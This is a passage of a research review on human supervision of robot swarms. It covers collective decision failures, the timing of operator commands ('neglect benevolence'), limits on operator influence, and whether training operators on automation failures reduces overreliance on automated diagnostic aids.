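When two collectives converge on one site, the icon display makes the conflict hard to notice. The blue half of a target shows support only from the collective that supports it most, so a second collective can build support without changing the icon. The operator has to open the target's information window to see support from both. *Abandon* solves the problem if the operator issues it early, preferably to the collective with the better alternative. Issuing *decide* to both collectives makes them race for the site, and one must lose. The testbed's design implies these points, but Cody and colleagues did not report how often such conflicts occurred.

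A central controller could prevent the conflict by assigning each site to one collective. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) prefer central control for missions with severe consequences, partly because local choices can conflict with the wider objective. However, central control depends more on communication, so they propose protecting it with backup command nodes and several routes for messages.

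Fragmentation occurs when a swarm splits into groups that are out of contact with each other. The survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a particular concern because robots' movements change which of them can communicate. One command can serve any number of robots in a connected swarm, but after a split the operator may have to command each group separately, so the effort grows with the number of groups.

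An operator watching a map of individual robots would see a widening gap. A summary display might show the swarm's centre in empty space between two groups. Slowing the leading robots or ordering the swarm to gather could help if the groups can still receive commands, but sending the leaders further ahead would widen the gap. No command can reach the testbed's lost vehicles.

A decision can stall when two sites keep similar levels of support. Vehicles that leave one camp may rejoin it or join the other, and the quorum rule, which requires 15 matching messages in a row, makes agreement harder still. If messages were independent and 90% of them supported one site, the chance that the next 15 would all support it would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. At 70% support the chance would be about 0.5%, and with two equal camps about 3 in 100,000.

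The sign of a deadlock is two blue halves that stay at similar brightness while few vehicles commit. *Investigate* can break the deadlock, but it recruits only uncommitted vehicles, so it does little when nearly every vehicle already supports a site. *Abandon* for the weaker site would then be more effective because it releases that site's supporters. Operators could also mistake a slow decision for a deadlock. The decision model is designed to take longer when every known option is poor, which gives vehicles time to find a better one. Operators should therefore check the sites' values before they intervene, because it may be better to wait if both are low.

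### Old information and sudden changes in size

Information about a collective is old by the time it reaches the operator. Kolling and colleagues identify delay, limited bandwidth and reports that arrive at different times as practical problems for swarm operators. The delay in the testbed is mild. Its vehicles fly at 60 km/h, so a report from a target 350 m away is at least 21 seconds old when the vehicle reaches the hub, compared with 9 seconds for a target at 150 m. Early estimates of a target's value also fluctuate because they come from a few vehicles with a 10% error, so a target of value 0.9 can briefly look as good as one of 1.0.

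The operator may notice values that jump, or a count that does not change after a command. Operators naturally repeat the command, but each further *investigate* adds ten supporters, so they may overshoot before the first result appears. Waiting for another report is safer if time allows. Experts in Naiseh and colleagues' study warned that explanations of a swarm's behaviour can also be out of date, and one preferred to withhold such explanations from operators. Showing the age of each report would be better than asking operators to estimate it. Training could then focus on which commands are safe to give on old information.

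Swarms can also change size abruptly when robots fail, leave for another task or join the mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 34 participants that tested how such changes affect workload. Participants watched seven-second clips of flocking drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. The second used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16.

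Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, participants tended to rate their workload as equal or higher after a small decrease and equal or lower after a small increase. These differences faded when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that workload from a larger swarm lingers after a small reduction, while a large change resets the operator's mental state.

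The workload ratings may have a simpler explanation, which is that people anchor each rating to the previous one. This would keep ratings high after a larger swarm and low after a smaller one, even if the effort did not carry over. Anchoring is less able to explain the loss of accuracy after large increases in swarm size, which matters more for training. The results support practising sudden increases, but participants only watched swarms of up to 24 drones and gave no commands, so the results cannot show which command an operator should give.

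A change in a collective's size also changes the effect of a command. If a collective of 200 lost 50 vehicles, *investigate* would move 6.7% of the remaining vehicles instead of 5%. Sixty supporters would make up 40% of the collective instead of 30%, but software that still used the original total would report 30%. An operator who sees every count drop at once should therefore check the new total before issuing *decide*.

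### What to teach about each command

Kolling and colleagues divide the ways of controlling a swarm into four methods, which make different demands on operators:

- **Choosing behaviours.** The operator selects an algorithm, such as one for flocking or dispersing, and the swarm runs it without further input. Operators have to recognise each behaviour and know when to switch. Switching again before the first behaviour has formed is a likely error.
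- **Setting parameters.** The operator changes a value such as the preferred distance between robots. The result emerges from many interactions, so it can be hard to predict, and an operator may keep adjusting a value before the last change has taken full effect.
- **Changing the environment.** The operator places virtual beacons or trails that influence the robots near them. The influence is local and lasts until it fades or the operator removes it, so a forgotten beacon can divert robots that arrive much later.
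- **Steering through leaders.** The operator controls a few robots, and their influence spreads to the rest. Continuous steering takes significantly more training and attention than occasional commands and usually needs a fast link. An operator who watches only the leaders may leave the other robots behind.

In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, untrained operators gathered more in a foraging task by choosing behaviours than by placing beacons. Beacons may need more training, or they may suit the task less well. Finding out which would require an experiment with trained operators.

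Cody and colleagues based the testbed's commands on the first method, since each command moves vehicles from one state to another. Operators need to know each command's effect, delay, scope and reversibility, and how people are likely to misuse it. The last column of this table is inferred from how the commands work, except for abandoning the best target, which operators did in earlier trials.

| Command | Effect | Delay | Scope | Reversibility | Likely misuse |
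|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigate* | Adds supporters to a target | A light turns red when ten vehicles have acknowledged it; recruitment continues afterwards | Ten uncommitted vehicles in one collective | The operator cannot cancel it | Repeating it and taking the added support for the collective's own judgement |
| *Abandon* | Makes a collective drop and ignore a target | Vehicles away from the hub receive it when they return | All supporters of that target in one collective | The operator can cancel it, but support has to build again | Abandoning the best target, or forgetting that the command is in force |
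| *Decide* | Commits two vehicles, which rapidly commit the others | Short | The whole collective | None once issued | Issuing it before vehicles have reported the distant targets |

The difference in reversibility suggests that operators in uncertain situations should try *investigate* first, then *abandon*, and *decide* last. *Investigate* carries some risk because the support it creates can spread, but it leaves the operator time to respond.

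Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich doubt that operators can supervise decentralised swarms well in real time. They consider it more practical to set constraints before a mission or to review behaviour periodically. However, their ratings of the designs summarise trends in the literature and are not measurements, and the testbed's operators made better choices than the collectives made alone. Their objection is stronger where the link is slow or unreliable. Operators there would need more practice in setting limits beforehand, such as areas the swarm must not enter, and less in correcting individual decisions.

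### Failures, signs, commands and exercises

The table below applies the analysis to the testbed. "Study" means an experiment measured both the failure and the effect of the command. "Part study" means researchers observed or measured only part of the row, and "inferred" means the row follows from the testbed's rules. All the exercises are proposals.

| Failure | Visible sign | Command | Training scenario | Basis |
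|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a site that is easy to evaluate | Support grows quickly for a near target while a better distant one has little | *Investigate* the distant target; hold back *decide* | The best target is 350 m away and the collective uses the original decision model | Study: Cody and colleagues |
| Two collectives converging on one site | The target's information window shows support from both | *Abandon* the target in one collective before either moves | Two collectives share a best target, but only one has a good alternative | Inferred |
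| Fragmentation | Vehicles remain away from the hub after it moves, or support lingers after *abandon* | No command reaches lost vehicles; do not repeat *abandon* | A hub moves and leaves several vehicles behind | Part study: researchers saw lost vehicles but did not test the response |
| Stalled consensus | Two targets keep similar support and few vehicles commit | *Abandon* the weaker target if the other is good; wait if both are poor | One run has two good targets and another has two poor ones | Inferred |
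| Old or delayed information | Values jump, or counts do not change after a command | Wait for a new report before repeating *investigate* | Reports arrive 20 seconds late without warning | Inferred |
| Abrupt change in size | All counts rise or fall together | Check the new total before *decide* | A collective loses 50 vehicles during a decision and later regains them | Part study: Hunt and colleagues measured accuracy and workload, but not commands |

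## Can operators learn when to intervene and when to wait?

Several corrections for the testbed's failures involve waiting, such as holding back a second *investigate* until a new report arrives. But if operators wait too long, the collective may commit to a nearby site. Operators therefore have to judge which command to give and when. The research on this skill was done with collectives rather than conventional automation, though mostly in simulation.

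### Neglect benevolence and neglect tolerance

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined neglect benevolence and proved that it exists in a class of linear dynamical systems, whose rate of change is a linear function of their state and inputs. Sycara, a co-author, set out the definition in a later talk, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016). The definition requires a description of how the swarm moves, a measure of performance, one command from the operator and a set of goal states. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

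When the measure is time, the definition becomes a short formula. Suppose the swarm is still following an old command and reaches state x(s) at time s. Let τ(x) be the time it needs to get from state x to the new goal once the new command is in force. The total time is then

T(s) = s + τ(x(s)).

Let T(s) be the total journey time, including the wait, if the operator gives the command at time s. The operator does better to wait if T(s) is smaller than T(0) for some later s, and the best moment is the s that makes T smallest. Waiting reduces the total time as long as each extra second shortens the rest of the journey by more than a second.

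Research on people who supervise several independent robots instead assumes that the operator should return to each robot promptly, before its performance suffers. The time an operator can leave a robot alone before this happens is called neglect tolerance, and it limits how many robots one person can handle. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle at most five.

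Someone used to operating independent robots may also respond promptly to a collective, where doing so can cause harm. But the same system can need both time without intervention and regular attention. A swarm might need 20 seconds to settle after a command and still drift off course if the operator ignores it for ten minutes.

### A worked example

Suppose the centre of a group moves along a line towards its goal g at a speed equal to its distance from that goal, so that x′ = g − x. It starts at 0 with g = 10, which gives x(t) = 10(1 − e⁻ᵗ). At time zero the mission changes, and the operator wants the centre to settle within 0.1 of 8.

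After the operator redirects the group, its distance from 8 shrinks exponentially. The remaining time is therefore ln(distance/0.1), or zero if the group is already within 0.1 of 8.

| Time of command | Position at that time | Distance from 8 | Remaining time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.00 | ln 80 = 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.68 | ln 16.8 = 2.82 | 3.82 |
| 1.56 | 7.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.56 |
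| 3 | 9.50 | 1.50 | ln 15.0 = 2.71 | 5.71 |

Waiting helps because the group moves faster when its goal is further away. The old command therefore moves it towards 8 more quickly than the new one would, and the operator only has to stop it from overshooting. The best time to intervene is when 10(1 − e⁻ᵗ) = 7.9, at t ≈ 1.56.

The ideal window is short because the group stays within 0.1 of 8 only until time 1.66. A command at 1.4 or 1.8 gives a total time of about 3 units, which is roughly 30% faster than redirecting at once but far slower than the best possible time. An operator who waits past about 2.2 would have done better to redirect at once.

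Sycara also points out that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. In this example, the operator must give the command between about 1.39 and 1.79 time units for the swarm to meet a deadline of 3.

Whether waiting helps in this example depends on where the new goal is and how the group moves. If the operator wanted the group at −8, a command at time zero would again take 4.38 time units, but waiting one time unit would raise the total to 5.96. If the group moved at constant speed, it would reach 7.9 at the same time whenever the operator redirected it on the way, so waiting would gain nothing. Sycara states that all stable linear time-invariant systems (those whose rules do not change over time) exhibit neglect benevolence. This does not mean that waiting is usually right, because a system meets the definition if even one of its states is neglect benevolent.

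The example also reduces the swarm to one number, which the operator knows exactly and without delay. Real swarms can break apart. In one of Sycara's illustrations, the swarm split when the operator gave the command immediately, and only four robots reached the new goal, but all of them reached it when the operator gave the command later.

### The foraging experiment

The term came from Walker's experiment with delayed communication and a predictive display. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100 m square containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over targets without finding them.

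Operators could stop the robots, broadcast a heading, or switch on flocking rules that pushed robots apart when they were closer than 1.5 m and drew them together when they were more than 3 m apart. Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. Another heading command brought the errors back. The flocking rules kept the swarm together, but the movements they caused made it harder for robots to estimate each other's headings. An operator who switched them on early therefore got a more compact swarm that was less likely to go the right way.

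Participants trained for ten minutes and then completed three missions in random order: one without the delay, one with it, and one with both the delay and the predictive display.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the target-rich region (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
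| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is a measure from graph theory that equals zero when the swarm has split and rises as the links between robots become denser.

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets people found. With the prediction, they still found one target fewer on average than without delay, but this difference was not significant, which explains the conflicting accounts of how well the prediction worked. With only 21 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the prediction fully offset the effect of delay.

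The evidence for neglect benevolence is less direct. People issued about a third fewer commands when there was a delay, and their swarms were better connected. Walker and colleagues conclude that the longer gaps between commands gave the swarm time to settle. However, the better-connected swarms found fewer targets. The experiment also varied the delay rather than how long people chose to wait, so it cannot show how many more targets people without a delay would have found by waiting longer. Kolling and colleagues summarise this research as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, but the figures above support that claim only for connectivity.

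Operators could also time the commands well in more than one way. Those who usually followed a heading with the flocking rules had better-connected swarms but larger heading errors. Those who seldom did so brought the robots to agreement on a heading more often but covered less ground. Both groups found similar numbers of targets. Instructors would do better to explain this trade-off than to teach one waiting time, because another mission might favour one approach. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports the same two strategies, apparently from the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

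Delay also changes when the operator has to act. In one of Sycara's demonstrations, a command at 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. If that swarm had the foraging study's delay of 10 seconds each way, the operator would have to send the command at 10.6 seconds, when the display showed the swarm as it was at 0.6 seconds. If the operator waited until the display showed the swarm in the right state, the command would arrive 20 seconds late. Operators who practised in a simulator without the delay would therefore learn to send the command too late.

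### How people learned the timing

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested whether people can learn the best moment to intervene. The operator had to divert a swarm to a new formation while it was still moving into another. The researchers could calculate the best time for the command, so they could measure how far off each person's timing was.

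People learned to approximate the optimal timing. Displays could also improve performance by showing "consensus variables", the quantities that robots bring into agreement by repeatedly adjusting to their neighbours. Sycara explains that such a display might help because people recognise a group partly by seeing its members move in the same way. Robots that are changing formation move in different directions, so it is hard to see when the swarm's current path comes closest to the path the operator wants.

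The abstract and Kolling and colleagues' survey both report the improvement, but neither gives its size. It is therefore unclear whether people came close enough to the optimum to do without an automated aid, or how much the displays helped.

The improvement could have come from instruction, practice or the display. Kolling and colleagues report that participants improved during the experiment, which suggests practice was important. Instruction before the first trial would mainly explain good performance from the start. A display that stayed the same throughout could not explain improvement by itself, but it could have helped participants learn more from each attempt. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give people the same amount of practice while varying the instruction and the display.

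People may have learned how the swarm moves, or they may have memorised a delay that suited the task. In the worked example, a memorised delay can transfer badly. Someone who had learned to wait 1.56 time units for a goal of 8 might wait just as long for a goal of 5. By then the group would have reached 7.9 and would have to come back, taking 4.93 in total. Redirecting it at once would have taken 3.91, and the best possible time is 0.67. A test of learning should therefore include goals that trainees have not practised. Proposals to teach swarm dynamics through adaptive instruction, which adjusts lessons to the trainee, are meant to build a broader understanding of how the swarm moves.

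### How an operator can undo a swarm's robustness

A badly timed command wastes time, but too many commands, or overly powerful ones, can remove the reason for using a swarm. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) warn that an operator with full authority becomes a potential single point of failure. A swarm can keep working after losing individual robots because no one robot decides for the group, but a mistaken operator can send all of them to the same wrong place. The risk is greatest when the operator has poor information or too much to attend to.

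Leaving the swarm alone is not always safe either. Crandall and colleagues simulated 100 robots choosing a site without an operator, with 30 runs in each of ten environments. In the easiest environment, 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site. In the hardest, only 3.3% did, while 68% committed to another site and 29% disappeared into traps. That environment had an adequate site near the hub and a better one further away, behind traps and obstacles. An operator who knew about the traps could have helped.

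Crandall and colleagues therefore propose shared control, in which the swarm treats the operator's input as additional information, not an order. In their preliminary interface, the operator places virtual attractors and repellents on a map. Robots sometimes ignore these markers, so some remain free to find a better site. The markers expire, so a distracted operator cannot trap the swarm in one place indefinitely. The operator must also wait before placing another, which limits repeated commands.

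These precautions are sensible, but Crandall and colleagues did not test the interface with people. They also expect that giving the operator more influence will reduce fault tolerance, and that good design can soften this trade-off, but the curves they use to illustrate it are hypothetical.

### An experiment on limiting influence

Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, tested shared control with a similar swarm. They name three ways to stop operators from suppressing useful group behaviour: training, a better display, and an interaction method that reduces the effect of bad input. Their experiments examined the interaction method.

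They began with two kinds of virtual beacon. The weaker kind attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby. The stronger kind also drew robots out of the hub, and those robots ignored any site outside the beacon's range. A simulated operator kept directing the swarm to an excellent site surrounded by traps. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weaker beacons and at least 80% with the stronger ones.

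Ashcraft and colleagues then wrote software to limit the stronger beacons. After a beacon called robots in a particular direction, the software let only one to five leave that way until others came back. If traps destroyed the first few, the rest would stay at the hub.

In the user study, 36 people each supervised 100 robots in three missions of up to about 16 minutes. Twelve people could place eight beacons at once, twelve could place one, and twelve could place one with the limiter running. Each person's display was accurate in one mission, left out some sites, including the best, in another, and gave wrong values for most or all sites in the third. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site. Without an operator, it did so in 34% of runs.

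| Operator | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, ignores the swarm's reports | 33% | 34% | 52% |
| Simulated, uses the swarm's reports | 46% | 42% | 63% |
| People, all missions | 69% | 61% | 50% |
| People, accurate information | 50% | 92% | 75% |
| People, missing sites | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People, wrong values | 92% | 58% | 42% |

The limiter helped both simulated operators but not the human ones. The simulated operators kept placing beacons on whichever site they rated best, and the limiter reduced the damage when they were wrong. People with eight beacons used them to explore and to check what the display showed, and the limiter would have restricted both uses. A developer who had tested the limiter only on simulated operators would have wrongly concluded that it helps people.

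The best amount of influence depended on how good the operator's information was. One beacon worked best when the information was accurate, and eight worked best when it was incomplete or wrong. Operators with poor information needed to search, and more beacons let them search more widely, even though the extra beacons also gave them more power to mislead the swarm.

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Each percentage for people with a given type of information comes from only 12 missions. The overall difference between the three levels of influence was not significant, but the interaction between influence and information was (p = 0.024). Ashcraft and colleagues compared 36 pairs of conditions, and eight differed significantly at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two. The general pattern is therefore more credible than any single comparison.

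Too much control sometimes prevented any decision. When people had accurate information and eight beacons, 4 of 12 missions ended without a choice, compared with none of 12 with one beacon. Operators could keep the robots from agreeing by repeatedly placing beacons over one site or many. Too little control could also prevent a decision. Some swarms remained split between two similar sites, and operators with the limiter could not push them towards either one. Six of the 36 missions with the limiter ended without a choice.

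An operator who sees a stalled decision therefore needs to know whether their own commands are causing it. They could check by not placing beacons for a short time. Each beacon in this study lasted about seven seconds, so its direct effect would soon fade. If support for one site then grew, the operator should keep waiting, but if the swarm stayed evenly split, the operator would probably need to intervene. Trainees could practise this check on both kinds of stalled decision, although nobody has tested it.

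### When to use training, a timing aid or a limit

An automated aid is the best choice when engineers can model the swarm accurately, measure its current state and express the goal as a number. Nagavalli and colleagues developed an algorithm that calculates the best time for one command. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) extended the idea to scheduling a swarm's behaviours for a series of goals. People are unlikely to consistently hit a window as short as the one in the worked example, but software could hold the command until the right moment.

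The aid's advice depends on the accuracy of its model. If the group in the example moved 20% more slowly than the model assumed, the aid would still recommend a command at 1.56, and the group would take 4.26 time units to settle. With a command at the best moment, it would settle in 1.95. Following the aid would still be better than redirecting the group at once, which would take 5.48, but an operator who noticed that the group was slow could do better by waiting longer.

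The way an aid presents its advice may also matter. Sycara describes an experiment where operators searched for victims while dealing with failures among independent robots. An alarm panel that listed every failed robot helped more than a queue that directed the operator to one robot at a time, even though the failures were all of the same kind and the two should have worked equally well. In a second experiment, where some failures took longer to fix, a queue that put the quickest repairs first improved performance, but by less than the researchers had predicted. These robots did not form a collective, so the results may not apply to collectives, but they suggest that developers should test a timing aid with operators before relying on the gain their model predicts.

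Limiting the operator's influence is preferable when a bad command could destroy robots and the swarm can detect the danger better than the operator can. This suits a minefield, for example, where the loss of the first few robots is a reason to hold back the rest. It is less suitable when the operator has vital information the robots cannot sense, or when the swarm needs the operator's help to break a tie. Commands that expire are a milder precaution, and probably a good default where operators may lose contact or turn to another task. Any limit should exempt emergency stop commands.

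Training is preferable when timing depends on a judgement that software cannot make. For example, an operator may know that a map is out of date, or that the mission needs a compact swarm more than an accurate heading. The case for training would be stronger if researchers had compared operators who received different instruction. Nagavalli and colleagues showed in 2015 that people can improve at timing a command. But Ashcraft and colleagues did not vary training, so their study does not establish whether trained people would have used eight beacons more sparingly.

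Operators will also need some training if the system includes an aid or a limiter. They need to know what the aid's model assumes to recognise when it no longer fits the swarm. They need to know that a limiter may hold robots back on purpose. Otherwise they may mistake a weak response for a failed command and send it again, as some operators in the testbed did with the *abandon* command.

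## Does experiencing failures in training reduce harmful reliance on automation?

Warning operators that a limiter may hold robots back, or that a timing aid may rest on a wrong model, helps only if they act on the warning during a mission. Psychologists have tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after experiencing its failures in training (failure-exposure training) than after only being told that it can fail. Failure-exposure training reduces harmful reliance, but mostly on the function that failed in training, and some errors remain.

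None of this evidence concerns a collective. In most of the experiments, one person worked with a conventional automated aid in a simulation of process control (keeping a technical process within safe limits). In the recent trials with AI, doctors received advice from a language model or an image-reading system.

### The simulated life-support system

The main experiments come from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology and use versions of AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. Its five subsystems control conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. They run automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. In most versions, it also lists the steps for dealing with the fault.

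Participants could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after 10 seconds, so every check left a record. Checking competed with two other required tasks: writing down one value every 60 seconds and clicking on a connection symbol as soon as it appeared.

The records give two measures of complacency. Clicks while no alarm is showing indicate how closely a person watches for faults the aid might miss. The share of relevant readings a person opens after an alarm indicates how thoroughly they verify the diagnosis.

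### Training with wrong diagnoses

Bahner led two experiments published in 2008, each with 24 participants. In one, some trainees saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might fail.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses from the aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. An exploratory analysis found that they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. They had apparently not learned to suspect that it had missed a fault, so there is little reason to expect fewer omission errors.

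The effect on commission errors is less certain. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that about 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few for a useful comparison between two groups. The people who made this error had generally checked less, so training that increases checking should reduce it. But the link is only a correlation, and careful people may both check more and make fewer mistakes, whatever their training.

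### Training with missed alarms

The other experiment, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey designed as a complement, exposed trainees to missed alarms. The analysis covers 23 engineering students and excludes one who did not follow the instructions. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid in three 20-minute units containing ten faults in total.

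The experimenters told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then correctly detected and diagnosed all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. Trainees in the second group recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each unit so that they would know about the misses.

The test followed in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

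| Measure in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

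Trainees who had experienced missed alarms were much less likely than other trainees to overlook a fault the first time the automation failed to report one (an omission error), but they were just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis (a commission error).

The percentages at the first miss match 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. With groups this small, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the table suggests, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p < 0.01, one-tailed). Bahner and colleagues also describe the fault records and feedback as part of the exposed group's training, so the result supports exposure with feedback, and exposure alone might do less.

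The difference between the groups almost disappeared at the second miss. People who had received only a warning seem to have learned from the first miss in the test what the others had learned in training. The main benefit of the training was therefore that people experienced their first failure where it could do no harm. How much this matters depends on the harm an early mistake on the job could do, and it matters a great deal if the first missed alarm could kill someone.

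Watching for faults and verifying diagnoses also seem to be separate habits. On the first nine faults, participants who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it opened 49%. The two groups did not differ in how closely they watched the system between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs.

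### A test one week later

Both experiments leave open whether the lessons last. A 2016 experiment with 45 people included both kinds of failure and tested participants a week after training. They trained for 3.5 hours in a simulated process control environment with one of three versions of an automatic repair system:

- a fully reliable version, which detected and correctly diagnosed faults
- a version prone to wrong diagnoses, which detected faults but could misidentify them
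- a version prone to misses, which could fail to detect faults.

In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered the wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

This agrees with Bahner and colleagues' finding that experiencing misses does not protect people against wrong diagnoses. It also raises the possibility that such experience makes them more vulnerable. An aid that sometimes stays silent but is always right when it raises an alarm gives people good reason to believe its alarms. Trainees who came to trust the alarms were right about the aid they trained with but wrong about the one in the test. The experimenters did not establish that this was the cause.

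Differences in trust that came from the training disappeared during the test session, as might be expected once everyone was meeting the same failures. Instructors therefore cannot count on a course to keep operators' trust at a particular level. Testing people a week after training makes this experiment more relevant to deployment than same-day testing would, but operators may wait months between a course and their first real failure.

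### One failure against twenty correct diagnoses

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops that arise when people work with a reliable aid. Each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary. Skipping a check saves effort and usually has no bad consequence, so people skip more. A failure has the opposite effect, which Manzey and colleagues expected to be stronger.

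The experiment tested this with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the working session. In all four groups, it then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one at the end. The students expected the session to continue, so the final failure surprised them.

Participants' ratings of trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the decline. Participants did not check less as their trust recovered. In the two longer sessions, those who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, so they skipped about a third as many.

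The table shows how many people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, an early failure cut commission errors by about three-quarters, a difference of only seven people. Manzey and colleagues report p < 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05.

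Nearly all of the difference also came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three people who had not experienced an earlier failure made the error, compared with two who had. The protection may fade during a long run of good results, or this may be chance, and the experiment is too small to tell which. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. The question matters for training because a good system rarely fails, so operators will usually have seen many successes before they need what the training taught them.

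The early failure in this experiment came at the start of the working session, after a practice trial in which every diagnosis was correct, so the experiment tested something closer to early failure on the job than failure in training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that all participants had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and had been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. A fifth of those without an earlier failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

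Exposure to failures might also cause under-reliance by making people so suspicious that they waste time or reject good advice. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people took to verify a diagnosis, so the more thorough checking did not obviously take longer. An aid that failed often in training could still have a different effect.

### Checks that do not work

More checking does not always prevent an error. In an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues report in the same paper, 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis. Only seven had skipped necessary checks, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

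Participants who caught the error spent much longer on readings that contradicted the diagnosis. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis after looking at some or all of the contradictory readings spent no longer on them than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants looked at the readings without taking them in.

The experiment with 88 students examined this more directly. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the participant had seen. The 11 people who had followed the wrong diagnosis fell into three groups:

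- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much too low.
- One remembered the contradictory readings correctly and followed the diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason.

By comparison, only 4 of the 77 people who had rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked. Memory is an imperfect measure of attention, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember the readings as matching it. But the results of both experiments were in the same direction.

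An instructor who only counts how many readings trainees check would therefore miss some who need help. One possible exercise, which these experiments did not test, is to ask trainees before they open a reading what it should be if the diagnosis is right. Normal and abnormal readings would then lead to different answers, and trainees could not complete the exercise without thinking about the value.

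### Longer training

If experience changes how people rely on automation, more practice might help. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared 30 and 60 minutes of automation training among 120 non-pilots. In a flight simulation, participants had to steer, manage fuel and detect malfunctions of an automated monitoring system. The automation's reliability was low, moderate or high. Everyone also practised for ten minutes without automation.

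High, constant reliability made people worse at detecting malfunctions. Singh and colleagues' summary of their results mentions no effect of training length. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the summary doesn't support the idea that doubling the training time reduces complacency.

The feedback loops that Manzey and colleagues describe could explain why longer training might not help. An extra half-hour with an aid that always works gives operators more evidence that they don't need to check it, while one that includes failures could have the opposite effect. A required number of training hours is therefore a poor guide to how well operators will check the system, unless the requirement also specifies what happens in those hours.

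### Can training prevent automation bias?

The most influential objection to relying on training comes from a research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. They argued that both problems depend on attention, and that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention and they give less of it to whatever the automation seems to be handling.

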